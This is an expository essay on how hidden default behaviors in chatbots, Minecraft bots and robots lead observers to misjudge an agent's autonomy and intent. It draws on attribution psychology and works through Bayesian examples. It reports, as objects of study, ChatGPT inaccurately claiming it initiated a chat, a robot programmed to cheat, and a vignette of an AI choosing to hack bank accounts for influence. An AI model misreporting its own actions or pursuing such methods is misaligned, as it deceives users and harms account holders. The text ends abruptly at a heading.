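# Hidden Default Behaviors and Mistaken Judgments of an Agent's Autonomy and Intent

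## What a default behavior is and what the observer is judging

A default behavior is anything a system does because of a preset rule or setting, without anyone or anything choosing it at the time. Chess programs, robots and software agents built on language models all contain such rules because they need something to do when a search runs out of time, a message arrives empty or a timer goes off. The engineers who wrote the rules usually know about them. An observer is anyone who judges an agent from its behavior, such as a user, bystander, journalist or professional evaluator. Observers often do not know about the rules and may credit the agent with a decision it never made.

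In September 2024, Reddit user SentuBill opened OpenAI's ChatGPT app and found a conversation that the chatbot seemed to have started by asking how the user's first week at high school had gone. ChatGPT was not known for starting conversations, so SentuBill typed, "Did you just message me first?" Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* quotes the reply, "Yes, I did!", which was followed by an explanation about wanting to check in. Another user reported a similar message about health symptoms from the week before.

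Some journalists took this for a new product feature. The technology site BGR reported that OpenAI seemed to be already testing it, and the same guess appears in Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024). OpenAI then explained that the model had been trying to respond to "a message that didn't send properly and appeared blank". With no text to answer, it produced either something generic or something based on ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from earlier chats. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

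OpenAI gave the same wording to Futurism, where Tangermann works, and to Laptop Mag, so the two reports amount to one source, and neither includes a server record of the failed message. According to Laptop Mag, SentuBill opened the app as normal and found the conversation already there, but OpenAI did not explain in its statement where the blank message came from. Its explanation is still the best available because it accounts for the personal details in the messages without assuming that ChatGPT gained a new ability for a few days and then lost it.

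### Four questions about an act

The name "ChatGPT" covers several things. The model is the trained network that produces the text. The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, parses its output, runs its tools and decides when to call it again. In a chat product, the scaffold also fetches stored memories and displays the reply. The operator is the person or organization that configures and runs the system, here OpenAI. The environment is everything else the system responds to or acts on, including the user, the phone and the network connection.

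The same division holds in quite different systems. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham et al., 2025) describes MINDcraft, a platform on which language models control characters in the video game Minecraft. It has a layer that calls the model, a main loop that handles messages, a library of commands, and a separate module for default behaviors. Minecraft itself is the environment. An attribution is a judgment about which of these parts produced an act. It helps to break that judgment into four questions: what started the act (trigger), what chose it (selection), what filled in its details (execution), and whether it was chosen for its effect (aim).

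The trigger of the high school message, if OpenAI is right, was the blank message. The model started nothing.

Selection is harder to attribute because it depends on which act the observer means. If the act is writing to the user at all, the scaffold selected it through the ordinary rule that every incoming message gets a reply, and no step compared writing with staying silent. If the act is asking about school rather than asking what the user needed, the model selected it from the many things it could have written with nothing to answer. Execution is easier to attribute, since the model wrote the words and the memory feature supplied the detail about school.

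The last thing the observer judges is the model's aim. A friend who sends that message wants to know how the week went, or wants the other person to feel remembered. The reply about checking in describes an aim like this, but it is weak evidence because the same reply was wrong about the trigger. OpenAI's account rules out the aim of making contact, because the model had no choice about whether to make contact. The exchange is too short to show whether the model picked the topic of school for its effect on the reader.

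A rival explanation at the time was that a user had staged the log as a joke. Benjamin de Kraker, an AI developer, showed on video that anyone could produce a very similar log by giving ChatGPT a custom instruction to speak first and then deleting the opening message. Reports from other users make a hoax less likely to explain the whole episode, though any single screenshot could still be fake.

Similar reports appeared again in December 2025. Cubbins, writing for the technology site PiunikaWeb, describes screenshots in which ChatGPT 5.2 opens a new chat by offering to help with "worldbuilding" and then, when the user asks about it, replies that it "cannot initiate contact". Cubbins considers two explanations, a return of the old bug or one of two features that by then made ChatGPT write first by design, and thinks a bug is more likely. The article cites no statement from OpenAI about the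 new reports, so the cause is unconfirmed.

Those features matter because they make an unexpected message from ChatGPT today more likely to come from a feature than from a bug. OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) explains that it was meant to help people who don't know what to ask. OpenAI later retired Pulse and pointed its users to scheduled tasks, according to Pulse 2.0, an unrelated business news site. Then came Dots, personal agents that can keep working after the user closes the chat and can suggest or complete next steps, as Keverenge (2026) reported at their launch in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers on December 2, 2026.

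### Kinds of default

Defaults differ in how much of an act they account for. Six kinds come up again and again:

- A fallback routine runs when the normal way of choosing an action fails, times out or returns nothing usable. In Azalea, a code library for Minecraft bots, a bot whose route search times out with no partial path to try will search again unless the programmer has turned this off. (A move that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reportedly played in 1997 was a fallback too.)
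- A background reflex watches the surroundings and reacts without waiting for the model. MINDcraft calls these "modes", and one of them makes a bot defend itself.
- A timer starts an act at a set hour or interval. A daily briefing from ChatGPT works this way, and so does a heartbeat, the timer in some scaffolds that wakes an agent at set intervals.
- A preset parameter tells a planner which moves it may consider. In *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, a route-planning plugin for Minecraft bots, the setting that allows a bot to break blocks is on from the start, so a bot with orders to come here may dig through somebody's wall to do it.
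- An automatic prompt is text that the scaffold feeds to the model when no person has typed anything. MINDcraft has a goal command that keeps a bot working endlessly in this way.
- A silent substitution puts another model in place of the one the user picked. In the OpenAI forum thread *Model selection not being honored*, users suspect that ChatGPT does this once they pass some unseen quota; these are complaints, and nobody in them has shown the cause.

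A reflex can trigger, select and execute an act by itself, in which case the act is not evidence about the model. A timer or an automatic prompt supplies the trigger and often nothing else. In the mixed case of the wall-digging bot, a person supplied the trigger by calling the bot, the planner selected the route through the wall, and the preset parameter made that route available. When one model is silently substituted for another, the substitute may well have made a real choice, but the observer credits it to the wrong model.

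Automatic prompts are easy to overlook in research as well as in products. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) covers 18 runs in which agents had no external task, and it sorts their behavior into patterns such as systematic production and inquiry into their own workings. "Left alone" here means that the agents ran in a continuous loop with persistent memory, and the loop kept them active by feeding their own output back to them. They kept acting because of the scaffold. What they did is better evidence about the model, and the paper attributes it to patterns from training on human writing, without claiming self-awareness.

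Human remote control is another hidden cause, and it's easily confused with default behaviors. When a person steers a robot from another room, the decisions are that person's, made at the time and quite possibly with an aim. This changes what an observer should expect next. A default tends to do the same thing when the same conditions return, however foolish the result, whereas a hidden person can notice that the situation has changed, get bored, or play to the audience. De Kraker's staged chat falls somewhere in between, since a person planned the effect in advance and left a standing instruction to produce it.

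### Autonomy, initiative and intent

People often confuse autonomy, initiative and intent. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) define autonomy as operating without direct intervention by humans or others, with some control over one's own actions and internal state. Even a simple machine can be autonomous in this sense. They list pro-activeness as a separate property, meaning goal-directed behavior that takes the initiative and does not merely respond to the environment. For judging a particular act, initiative means starting something that no instruction, timer or preset rule called for. Intent means choosing an act for an effect one expects it to have.

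*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) gives two examples of autonomous systems that it does not consider agents: a thermostat and a small program that shows an icon when new mail arrives. Both act without human intervention, but they lack the flexibility, including the capacity to take initiative, that the paper's definition of an agent requires.

A claim of intent is useful when it predicts something that the fixed rule does not, for instance that the system would have acted differently had it expected a different result. Without such a prediction, "intent" is only a way of talking. Wooldridge and Jennings cite an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who wrote that it is perfectly coherent to treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. But this description adds nothing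 for anyone who knows how a switch works. Saying that the thermostat wants the room warm likewise adds nothing for anyone who knows its rule.

Suppose someone schedules ChatGPT to post a news summary every morning at eight. Each post is autonomous because nobody is at the keyboard, but it shows no initiative because a timer triggers it, and the obvious intent behind it belongs to the person who set it up. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* also describes monitoring tasks, which check for changes at intervals and send a notification only when something relevant has turned up. A timer still starts every run, but each run now involves a choice between writing and staying silent. If the model makes that choice, an observer can learn something about the model from it.

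The hardest of these cases is a reflex that the model could have switched off but left on. In MINDcraft, the model can request a list of its modes and turn each one on or off. If the bot kills a cow while the hunting mode is on, the reflex started, selected and carried out the act. If the model never requested the list, the killing is attributable only to the reflex. But if the model requested the list, wrote a plan that relied on the mode for food, and left it on for that reason, the killing serves the model's aim, even though the model selected no particular cow. It is also common for the model to be shown the list and do nothing in response. This gives an observer little evidence of intent, because a model that approves of the mode and a model whose output never mentions it would both leave it on.

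### Two errors, and from whom a default is hidden

An observer can mistake a default for a choice, as people did when they read loneliness or attentiveness into ChatGPT's reply to a blank message. Knowing how an agent works makes the opposite mistake of excusing a choice as a default more tempting. MINDcraft gives the model a command to attack and kill the nearest creature of a given type. To someone watching the game, a cow killed by that command looks much like one killed by the hunting reflex, so an observer who has just learned about the reflex may dismiss both kills as defaults.

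The second error often comes from stopping after the first of the four questions. An observer who says "It was only a timer" has explained why an agent started running at three in the morning, but not why it then sent one email rather than another. This will probably become the more common error with products such as Dots, which run in the background by design, because observers will nearly always have some timer or rule to point to.

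A default behavior can be hidden from some people and not others, and the error a person is likely to make depends on what that person can see. The clearest case is a default hidden from users. OpenAI's help page addresses people who received a "Weekly finances update" they never created, and explains that connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may set up the task automatically. The rule is public, but to a user who hasn't read that page, the chatbot appears to have decided on its own to look at their spending.

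Evaluators have the same trouble with software they did not write. A recording of a Minecraft bot going through a wall doesn't show the route planner's settings. Even the person who runs the bot may not have chosen them. A setup guide from Lemonade Server, software for running language models, includes a ready-made MINDcraft configuration file for readers to use in place of their existing one. The file turns on self-defense and hunting and turns off "cowardice", so someone who pastes it in may enable hunting without noticing.

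Developers may not immediately know why their own systems behave as they do. On February 19, 2025, many ChatGPT users got blank responses for about an hour and a half. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) traces the failure to a misconfigured internal experiment that unintentionally set off a surge of traffic. The company's engineers had to find that cause before they could begin to restore the service. A developer's first explanation of an odd act is therefore less reliable than one that follows an investigation.

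Finally, a default can be hidden from the model. A model works from the text the scaffold passes to it, which may not include the reason for the call. If SentuBill's blank message left nothing visible, the model's input began with its own question about school, and "Yes, I did!" was a natural thing to write next. TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* reports that the model also wrote that it could now start conversations to follow up on old topics. Fifteen months later, its successor wrote that this was impossible. Both models could have given these answers without any record of what had started the chat.

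## Why observers read defaults as choices

People who see something act but cannot see the cause tend to describe it as wanting something. In the best-known demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all made of cardboard, moved around a rectangle with a side that opened like a door. The students' only task was to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 wrote about living things, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman.

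These results are easy to overinterpret. A student who writes that a triangle lost its temper doesn't necessarily believe that it has one. Heider and Simmel used such words in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been hard to follow, and they said they were not testing whether viewers were correct. Their film also has a plot, which includes a chase, a fight and an escape. Many researchers kept using it for decades, according to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a later study whose 32 new animations also depict social plots. Most of the evidence therefore concerns movement that someone arranged to look social.

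Many defaults look purposeful because a programmer wrote them for a purpose. For example, a Minecraft bot running on MINDcraft has a self-defense reflex that makes it hit back when attacked. An observer who sees an aim behind this act is right, but the aim is the programmer's and was set before the fight began.

### Discounting a cause the observer knows about

Observers can correct a first impression of purpose if they know of another cause. The discounting principle, which the psychologist Harold Kelley described in the early 1970s, holds that people give a cause less credit for an effect to the degree that other possible causes are present. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates this with a new sprinkler system. The owner finds the lawn wet in the morning and concludes that the sprinklers worked, but becomes less sure after reading in the newspaper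 that it rained overnight. The sprinklers may still have worked, but the rain alone would explain the wet grass.

How far the owner's confidence should fall depends on how likely each cause was beforehand, how reliably each one wets a lawn, whether the two tend to occur together and how many other causes there are. Psychologists call it "explaining away" when confidence drops back to where it was before the owner saw the lawn. Some reserve "discounting" for a fall below that level, which is harder to justify. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report that some researchers find people discount too little or not at all, while others find they discount too much.

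The most famous evidence of too little discounting comes from Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. In the study, 51 Duke University students read an exam question and then a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer. The question either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

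When the writer had a choice, readers' average estimate of the writer's support for Castro was 59.6 for a pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for an anti-Castro one, a gap of 42 points. When the instructor had assigned the side, the estimates were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap fell by half, to 21 points, but it would have disappeared if readers had ignored the essay. In a second experiment, with speeches for a college debate, the gap again fell by half, from 35 points to 18. The students understood that an assigned speaker had little choice, since those who judged an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students had written an assigned speech themselves just beforehand, but this made no systematic difference.

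Readers' estimates averaged 59.6 for the chosen pro-Castro essay and 44.1 for the assigned one. This result is often exaggerated. In-Mind's *Why do we so often ignore the influence of situations on behavior?*, for example, wrongly reports that readers judged the two "just the same". Estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay also varied far more than any others, because some readers dismissed the essay almost entirely while others took it close to face value.

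Halving the gap may not have been a mistake. Someone who wrote a fluent defense of Castro might already have known the arguments, and people who know the arguments for a position are a little more likely to hold it. Jones and Harris considered this possibility. In a third experiment, they used taped speeches for and against racial segregation. Listeners heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, but they still inferred attitudes from assigned speeches. Jones and Harris tentatively concluded that people give outside pressure less weight than a rational analysis would.

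So knowing about a default probably helps an observer of software, but only partly. Someone who has read that ChatGPT was replying to a blank message may still feel that the chatbot is attentive.

### A cause the observer has never heard of

Every reader of an assigned essay in the Castro experiment could see the assignment. Discounting means comparing possible causes, so a reader who hadn't seen the exam question would have had nothing to weigh against the writer's own opinion. Jones and Harris did not test that version, but most people who encounter a hidden default are in that reader's position.

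Observers can mistake a default for a choice at either of two stages. Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish learning that rain can wet a lawn from judging whether rain wet it this morning. Someone who has never heard of MINDcraft's hunting mode lacks the first kind of knowledge, so they will not consider the mode as an explanation when a bot kills a cow. Someone who knows about the mode but not whether it was switched on lacks only the second. They are in a much better position because they can doubt that the bot chose to kill the cow, and it is possible to calculate how strong that doubt should be.

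Hidden defaults also tend to produce the acts from which people infer most about an actor, those that are surprising and seem free. Jones and Harris predicted that freedom of choice would matter most when an opinion was unexpected, and their second experiment supported this. Few American students in the 1960s favored Castro. Having a choice moved the estimate of the speaker's attitude by 16 points for a pro-Castro speech and by less than one point for an anti-Castro speech. A default the observer has never heard of can easily make an act seem both surprising and free. Users did not expect ChatGPT to write first, for example, and they could see nothing that had made it do so.

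Experiments on fault trees suggest that observers who try to allow for causes nobody has thought of will do it badly. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a breakdown into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), tested students and car mechanics. One group of mechanics saw a full diagram of reasons a car won't start, including a branch for "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw the diagram with three major branches missing. They should have put all the failures from those branches under "all other problems", but they put only some of them there.

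Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that the omitted causes mostly fail to come to mind. The mechanics' case is worrying because they knew that batteries and ignition systems fail and had an explicit box for everything not shown, while someone watching an unfamiliar agent has neither advantage.

### How people spot automatic behavior

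People recognize some behavior as automatic and don't look for a goal behind it. Almost nobody wonders, for example, what a cashier hopes to achieve by asking whether a customer wants a receipt. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) argue that recognizing automatic behavior is a basic part of how people understand each other, and that psychologists have neglected it. Their two studies had 4,528 participants in total, all in the United States.

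In the first study, a survey of 2,962 people, Ullman and Bass explained the difference between acting automatically, or "going through the motions", and thinking things through. They then asked respondents to recall the past week and estimate what percentage of their interactions involved automatic behavior by the other person. The average was 44.5%. (The paper gives a confidence interval of 44.7% to 46.3%, which excludes the average, so one of these figures must be a misprint.) Answers clustered around 30% and 70%, so the average describes few people well. Age, sex, education, income and profession did not meaningfully separate the two clusters.

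About 1,500 people added an example. At least 35% of the examples came from customer service, but others came from people's personal lives. One woman described the "I'm paying attention script" her husband uses while looking at his phone.

For the second study, Ullman and Bass collected 90 YouTube clips, ten from each of nine categories such as advertisements, news, cooking and video diaries. Each of 1,566 participants watched 30 clips and rated the speakers from 0 to 100 on a single quality. Of these participants, 309 rated how automatic the speakers seemed, and the rest rated how informative, engaging, convincing or likable they were. Speakers in advertisements seemed the most automatic, and those in video diaries and commentary seemed the least.

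People gave these ratings quickly, in an average of 5.63 seconds after a clip ended. That was about the same as for informativeness (5.69) and slightly less than for likability (6.03). Ullman and Bass caution that this comparison is loose because participants had to watch each clip to the end and may have made up their minds at different points while watching.

The raters also agreed with each other. When Ullman and Bass repeatedly split them into two random halves, the halves' average ratings for each clip had a correlation of 0.939, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Automaticity ratings had no significant relationship with how engaging, convincing or likable a speaker seemed, but they had a moderate one with informativeness (0.446).

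The figure of 0.939 comes from comparing averages, which cancel out individual quirks. Each half had roughly 50 raters per clip. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, groups of that size would agree this closely even if two individual viewers' ratings correlated at only about 0.2. A crowd's judgment of whether a speaker seems scripted is very stable, much more so than one person's, and usually only one person sees an AI agent do something odd.

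Agreement also does not show accuracy, which Ullman and Bass did not measure. They say that the survey answers do not show how often people were acting automatically, and they did not compare the clip ratings with any record of which speakers had memorized their lines. The viewers could all have agreed and been wrong about the same speakers if they shared a misleading cue. Ullman and Bass give the example of an actor who rehearses the "uhhs" and "umms" that make a speech sound spontaneous.

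In other work with colleagues, they identified three likely cues to automatic behavior: repetition, signs of attention, and a lack of hesitations in speech. These cues don't transfer well to software. A typed message has no hesitations to notice. Repetition is a good sign of a fixed rule, but a person who sees only one odd message can't observe it. When a default leaves the wording to a language model, as the blank message did with ChatGPT, the text can refer to the user's own life, which looks a lot like attention.

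### Robots whose routines the researchers knew

To measure accuracy, researchers need an agent whose inner workings they know. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) programmed the one in *Improving Robot Transparency*, a small tracked robot called R5 that searches a space for humans. A planner picks among six routines according to their priorities and the robot's sensor readings. One routine makes the robot roam, another backs it away from obstacles, and another moves it about and flashes colored lights to get a possible human to move, so that a heat sensor can confirm the detection. A sleep routine gains priority over time until it shuts the robot down for a fixed interval to save battery power. The robot sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it.

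In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of R5 moving around in a pen and meeting a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included a live diagram that lit up each routine as it ran. Afterwards, participants explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each participant had seen scored the answers from 0 to 6. Scores averaged 1.86 for people who saw only the robot and 3.39 for those who also saw the diagram. In the second experiment, 55 visitors to a science center in Bristol saw the robot in person, with the diagram switched on for some periods and off for others. The averages were 1.89 without the diagram and 3.52 with it.

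The samples are small. The labels on the diagram were also legible, so some of the gain may come from people simply reading that a routine was called "Detect Human". This hardly weakens the practical point, since labels are meant to tell observers which routine is running. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its routines aloud and found a comparable improvement. Wortham's thesis, *Using Other Minds*, extends the finding to a diverse international sample.

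In their wrong answers, many people credited R5 with goals and abilities far more complex than its real ones. One participant with a technical degree thought it might be mapping the area so it could throw something into a bucket. Others connected its movements with a picture on display in the pen. Wortham and colleagues conclude that people without an accurate model made up a plausible story from whatever they could see. The mechanics had done something similar when they distributed the failures missing from their diagram among the causes it showed.

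People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among those who watched the video without the diagram, 68% said they understood what the robot was trying to do, although the group averaged less than 2 points out of 6.

Of the six routines, sleep is the closest to a hidden timer. In the video experiment, only one person connected the robot's pauses with sleep, even though the diagram lit up that routine every time. This was partly because the question was ambiguous, since R5 also stops briefly to scan its surroundings and most people thought of those stops. In the second experiment, the researchers asked specifically why the robot stopped with all its lights out, and six people answered correctly.

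Another robot experiment suggests that some preset acts look more deliberate than others. In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and two colleagues had Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale, play rock-paper-scissors against people. Hart outlines the design in a set of course slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In the control condition, Nico played 20 rounds fairly. In the other two, it cheated on three rounds, either by announcing a false result or by changing its hand after seeing the other player's.

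People who played against Nico when it cheated rated the game as less fair and honest, and they were more likely to treat the robot as an agent with a mind. But the researchers had programmed both the cheating and the fair rounds, so Nico had no more capacity to choose when it cheated than when it played fairly. Later researchers have suggested that people have something like a cheating detector, which a robot can set off. If that is right, a default that disadvantages the observer will look more intentional than one that doesn't. Players would be more suspicious of a bot that digs through a player's wall because of a route-planning setting than of the same bot digging through a hillside.

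### Dividing blame between a person and an AI

The robot experiments had one obvious actor. With AI agents, a person is often involved too, and observers have to divide responsibility between them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on this with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which somebody hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

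In the basic version, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides to do it by hacking. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The second experiment varied who chose the goal and the method. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI's blame was 47 and the user's 87. When the AI chose the method, the AI's blame was 74 and the user's 50. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence. The ratings were almost the same, at 73 for the AI and 49 for the user.

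Participants cared a lot about who selected the method and very little about who started the process. That is odd if people are as alarmed by machines taking initiative as the reaction to ChatGPT messaging users first suggests. With only about 50 people in each version, the study could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

The third experiment swapped the roles, which allowed the cleanest comparison of a person and a machine doing the same thing. When the AI said only to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts, the human's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same decision. The difference was wider when the hacker was following orders, with 87 for a human and 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

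The fifth experiment divided the AI into two parts, as one must when judging a real agent. A language model interpreted the user's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool received more blame (79) than the model (70), although the model had planned the hack and directed the tool step by step. Participants apparently gave more weight to carrying out the hack than to choosing it. An investigator who wants to know what an act reveals about a model should usually give more weight to the choice.

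Dividing the AI also reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. In the fourth experiment, adding a careless developer to the story likewise lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's much the same. The number of parties in a description affects how people judge each of them. A careless operator may therefore look less responsible in a report that lists a model, a tool and a timer than in one that just says "the AI".

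Participants read fictional stories that stated exactly who did what, so there was no hidden default to discover. The results show how people divide blame once they know the facts, but not how they would find them.

### Do people see too much mind in machines?

Evidence is mixed on the common view that people over-attribute minds to machines. The guesses about R5 and the reaction to Nico support it, but several findings go against it. These findings need to be sorted by type, because over-attribution can mean attributing too complicated a goal, too much of a mind or too much blame to a machine.

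The robot experiments are strong evidence about goals, because Wortham and colleagues knew what R5's goals were. They are harder to interpret as evidence about minds. Seeing the diagram of routines raised the share of video viewers who said the robot was thinking from 36% to 65%. At the science center the rise was smaller, from 46% to 56%, and could easily be chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence did not change in either experiment. If people attributed a mind to the robot only because they didn't know its mechanism, showing them the mechanism should have made them less likely to do so. Wortham and colleagues suspect that viewers had assumed getting around a room was easy and were surprised at how many steps it took. Someone who calls those steps "thinking" may understand the robot correctly and simply use the word in a broad sense.

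People often blame machines less than humans, as the swapped roles showed, but the earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review had mixed results. People blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and in a farming example blamed a robot less than a human or a company that made the same decision. Leniency can be justified, since an AI deserves less blame for following an order if it is less able to refuse. It is an error when the system had a real alternative and the observer assumes that it was only following a rule.

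People may make that kind of mistake about each other too. One participant in Ullman and Bass's survey found everything said at the doctor's office "fake and scripted", but a doctor can follow a routine and still care about the patient. Ullman and Bass discuss a barista who asks about milk out of habit and also wants to do the job well. They think an explanation without such intentions is simpler, but they accept that their data do not rule the intentions out. The software equivalent is an automatic behavior that a model deliberately leaves on.

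The direction of the error seems to depend mostly on which explanations observers have available. People who watch a lone robot in a pen, with no diagram, can explain its behavior only by its supposed plans, and they imagine elaborate ones. When a human is nearby giving orders, they assign much of the responsibility to the human. Observers who have just learned about a timer or a reflex may use that explanation too freely, though none of these experiments tested this directly. When the signs conflict, people may also fall back on what they already believe. In the second Castro experiment, readers who had to judge an assigned pro-Castro speech tended to guess an attitude close to their own. The correlation was 0.93, but it came from only seven people, and it disappeared among readers who had first written an assigned speech themselves.

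The wording of the question also matters. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of students why the two triangles fought and what kind of person each shape was, and naturally got answers about motives and character. Ullman and Bass cite evidence that people give habit too little credit as a cause of behavior. They suggest that "Why did you do that?" may prompt people to answer with beliefs and desires, and that people would readily use automatic explanations if offered them. The same probably holds for people who ask why a chatbot wrote to them.

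## Calculating how much an act shows when a default could have produced it

An act is weaker evidence about a model when a default could have produced it. Observers can calculate how much weaker with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. They compare how likely the act would be if a hypothesis about the model were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

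Take a MINDcraft bot that kills a cow one evening although nobody told it to. The hypothesis is that its model is disposed to hunt, meaning that it often orders a kill on its own. Suppose that one model in ten has this disposition, that such a model kills a cow on half of all evenings, and that any other model does so on one evening in a hundred. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 of these bots, none has a hunting reflex and 100 have a model disposed to hunt. On a given evening, 50 of those 100 kill a cow, as do 9 of the other 900. If an observer sees one of these 59 bots kill a cow, the probability that its model is disposed to hunt rises from 10% to 50 out of 59, or about 85%.

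Let D stand for "the model is disposed to hunt" and A for "the bot killed a cow". The vertical bar means "given".

P(D | A) = P(A | D) × P(D) / [P(A | D) × P(D) + P(A | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability before the sighting. Here the formula gives 0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90), which is again 0.85.

Next, we give all 1,000 bots a hunting reflex that kills a cow on 40% of evenings, whatever the model does. Among the 100 disposed bots, the reflex kills a cow in 40 cases, and the model orders a kill in half of the remaining 60. That makes 70 kills, so P(A | D) is now 0.70. Among the other 900, the reflex accounts for 360 kills and the models for about 5 more, so P(A | not D) is 0.406. About 435 bots kill a cow, and 70 of them have a disposed model, so the probability that a bot that killed a cow has a disposed model is 16%.

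An observer who has never heard of the reflex will still arrive at 85%, 69 points too high. The reflex makes little difference to how often a disposed bot kills a cow, but it makes the other bots about forty times more likely to do so. As a result, a kill is only 1.7 times as likely from a disposed bot as from any other, compared with 50 times as likely without the reflex.

A ratio of 1.7 is above 1, so the sighting is still some evidence for the suspicion. It also doesn't cancel earlier evidence. Someone who had good reason to start at 50% would end at 63%, and should not drop the suspicion just because a reflex exists.

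### When the default is only a possibility

An observer may know that MINDcraft has a hunting mode but not know whether it is on in this bot. If there is a 30% chance that it is on, the observer can average the two cases, weighting them by 30% and 70%. P(A | D) is then 0.56, P(A | not D) is about 0.129, and the probability that the model is disposed to the act is 33%.

The same kill should raise the observer's estimate that the reflex is on from 30% to 76%. Both explanations become more likely because both predict dead cows, but the reflex gains more. An unexpected act is therefore a good reason to look for a default.

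Even a small chance of a default can matter. If the observer thinks there is only a 5% chance that the reflex is on, the answer falls from 85% to 66%. But 66% is still much too high to dismiss the kill just because a reflex might have caused it. Almost any act could have come from some default, so an observer has to ask how often the default would have produced the act.

### A second run and repeated sightings

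If the observer knows the reflex was on, they put the probability that the bot is disposed to kill cows at 16%. They then switch the reflex off and watch for another evening, with everything else unchanged. Of the 70 disposed bots that killed a cow the first time, 35 will kill another, but only about 4 of the other 365 will. If this bot kills another cow, the probability rises to 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 9%, slightly below the original 10%.

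Watching more evenings with the reflex on is much less useful, because a rule fires every time its condition holds, and conditions often stay the same from one run to the next. If cows instead wandered past at random, giving the reflex a fresh 40% chance each evening, the evidence would gradually add up, and five kills in a row would raise the probability to 63%.

Suppose instead that 40% of the bots live so close to a herd that the reflex fires every evening, while the others would have to go looking for a cow. The 400 bots near a herd kill on all five evenings regardless of their models, and only 40 of them have a disposed model. Of the 60 disposed bots elsewhere, about two will happen to kill on all five evenings. The probability that a bot with five kills has a disposed model is about 10%, the same as before any kills and lower than after one. A perfect record is evidence of the reflex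 because even a disposed model hunts on only half of its evenings.

If one bug caused all the reported cases of ChatGPT messaging users first, twenty screenshots are hardly better evidence about the model than one.

Evenings without a kill are evidence too. If cows wander past at random, 14 kills in 20 evenings would give 79%, and 8 kills would give less than 1%. Both figures assume the 40% is right. A reflex that fired on 70% of evenings would also produce about 14 kills, without any involvement from the model.

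### Inferring a goal from movement

The calculation so far addresses whether the model or the reflex chose the kill. It doesn't show what goal a model disposed to hunt is pursuing. Researchers have also used Bayes' rule to infer goals, a method called inverse planning.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked places, and asked which place it was heading for. They compared the answers with this formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

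P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right comes from assuming that the dot plans. Each step counts against a route, so a dot with a given goal will usually take a short one, with some allowance for mistakes. In one maze, the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it. People then thought the place behind the gap was a less likely goal, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. When the wall had no gap, they did not draw this conclusion from the same path.

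A version of the formula that let the dot change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings of 16 participants, barely higher than the 0.96 of a crude rule that considered only the dot's latest step. Planning had a clearer advantage in a third experiment, on detours, where a version with intermediate goals reached 0.96 and the crude rule 0.54.

Under every hypothesis in these experiments, the dot has a goal. Participants were told that they were watching members of an intelligent alien species. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that in real life people may first have to work out whether they are watching an intentional agent. Ullman and Bass argue that this kind of model leaves out another judgment people make, which is that someone is following a script and has no goal to infer.

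The omission matters most when behavior repeats. In the detour experiment, paths that repeatedly passed through the same out-of-the-way point were strong evidence that the agent meant to go there. But a navigation program with a fixed waypoint would produce the same paths. Someone who applies inverse planning to a default will therefore become more confident of a goal with each repetition, even though the repetition may only show that the condition that triggers the default still holds.

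### Allowing for habits

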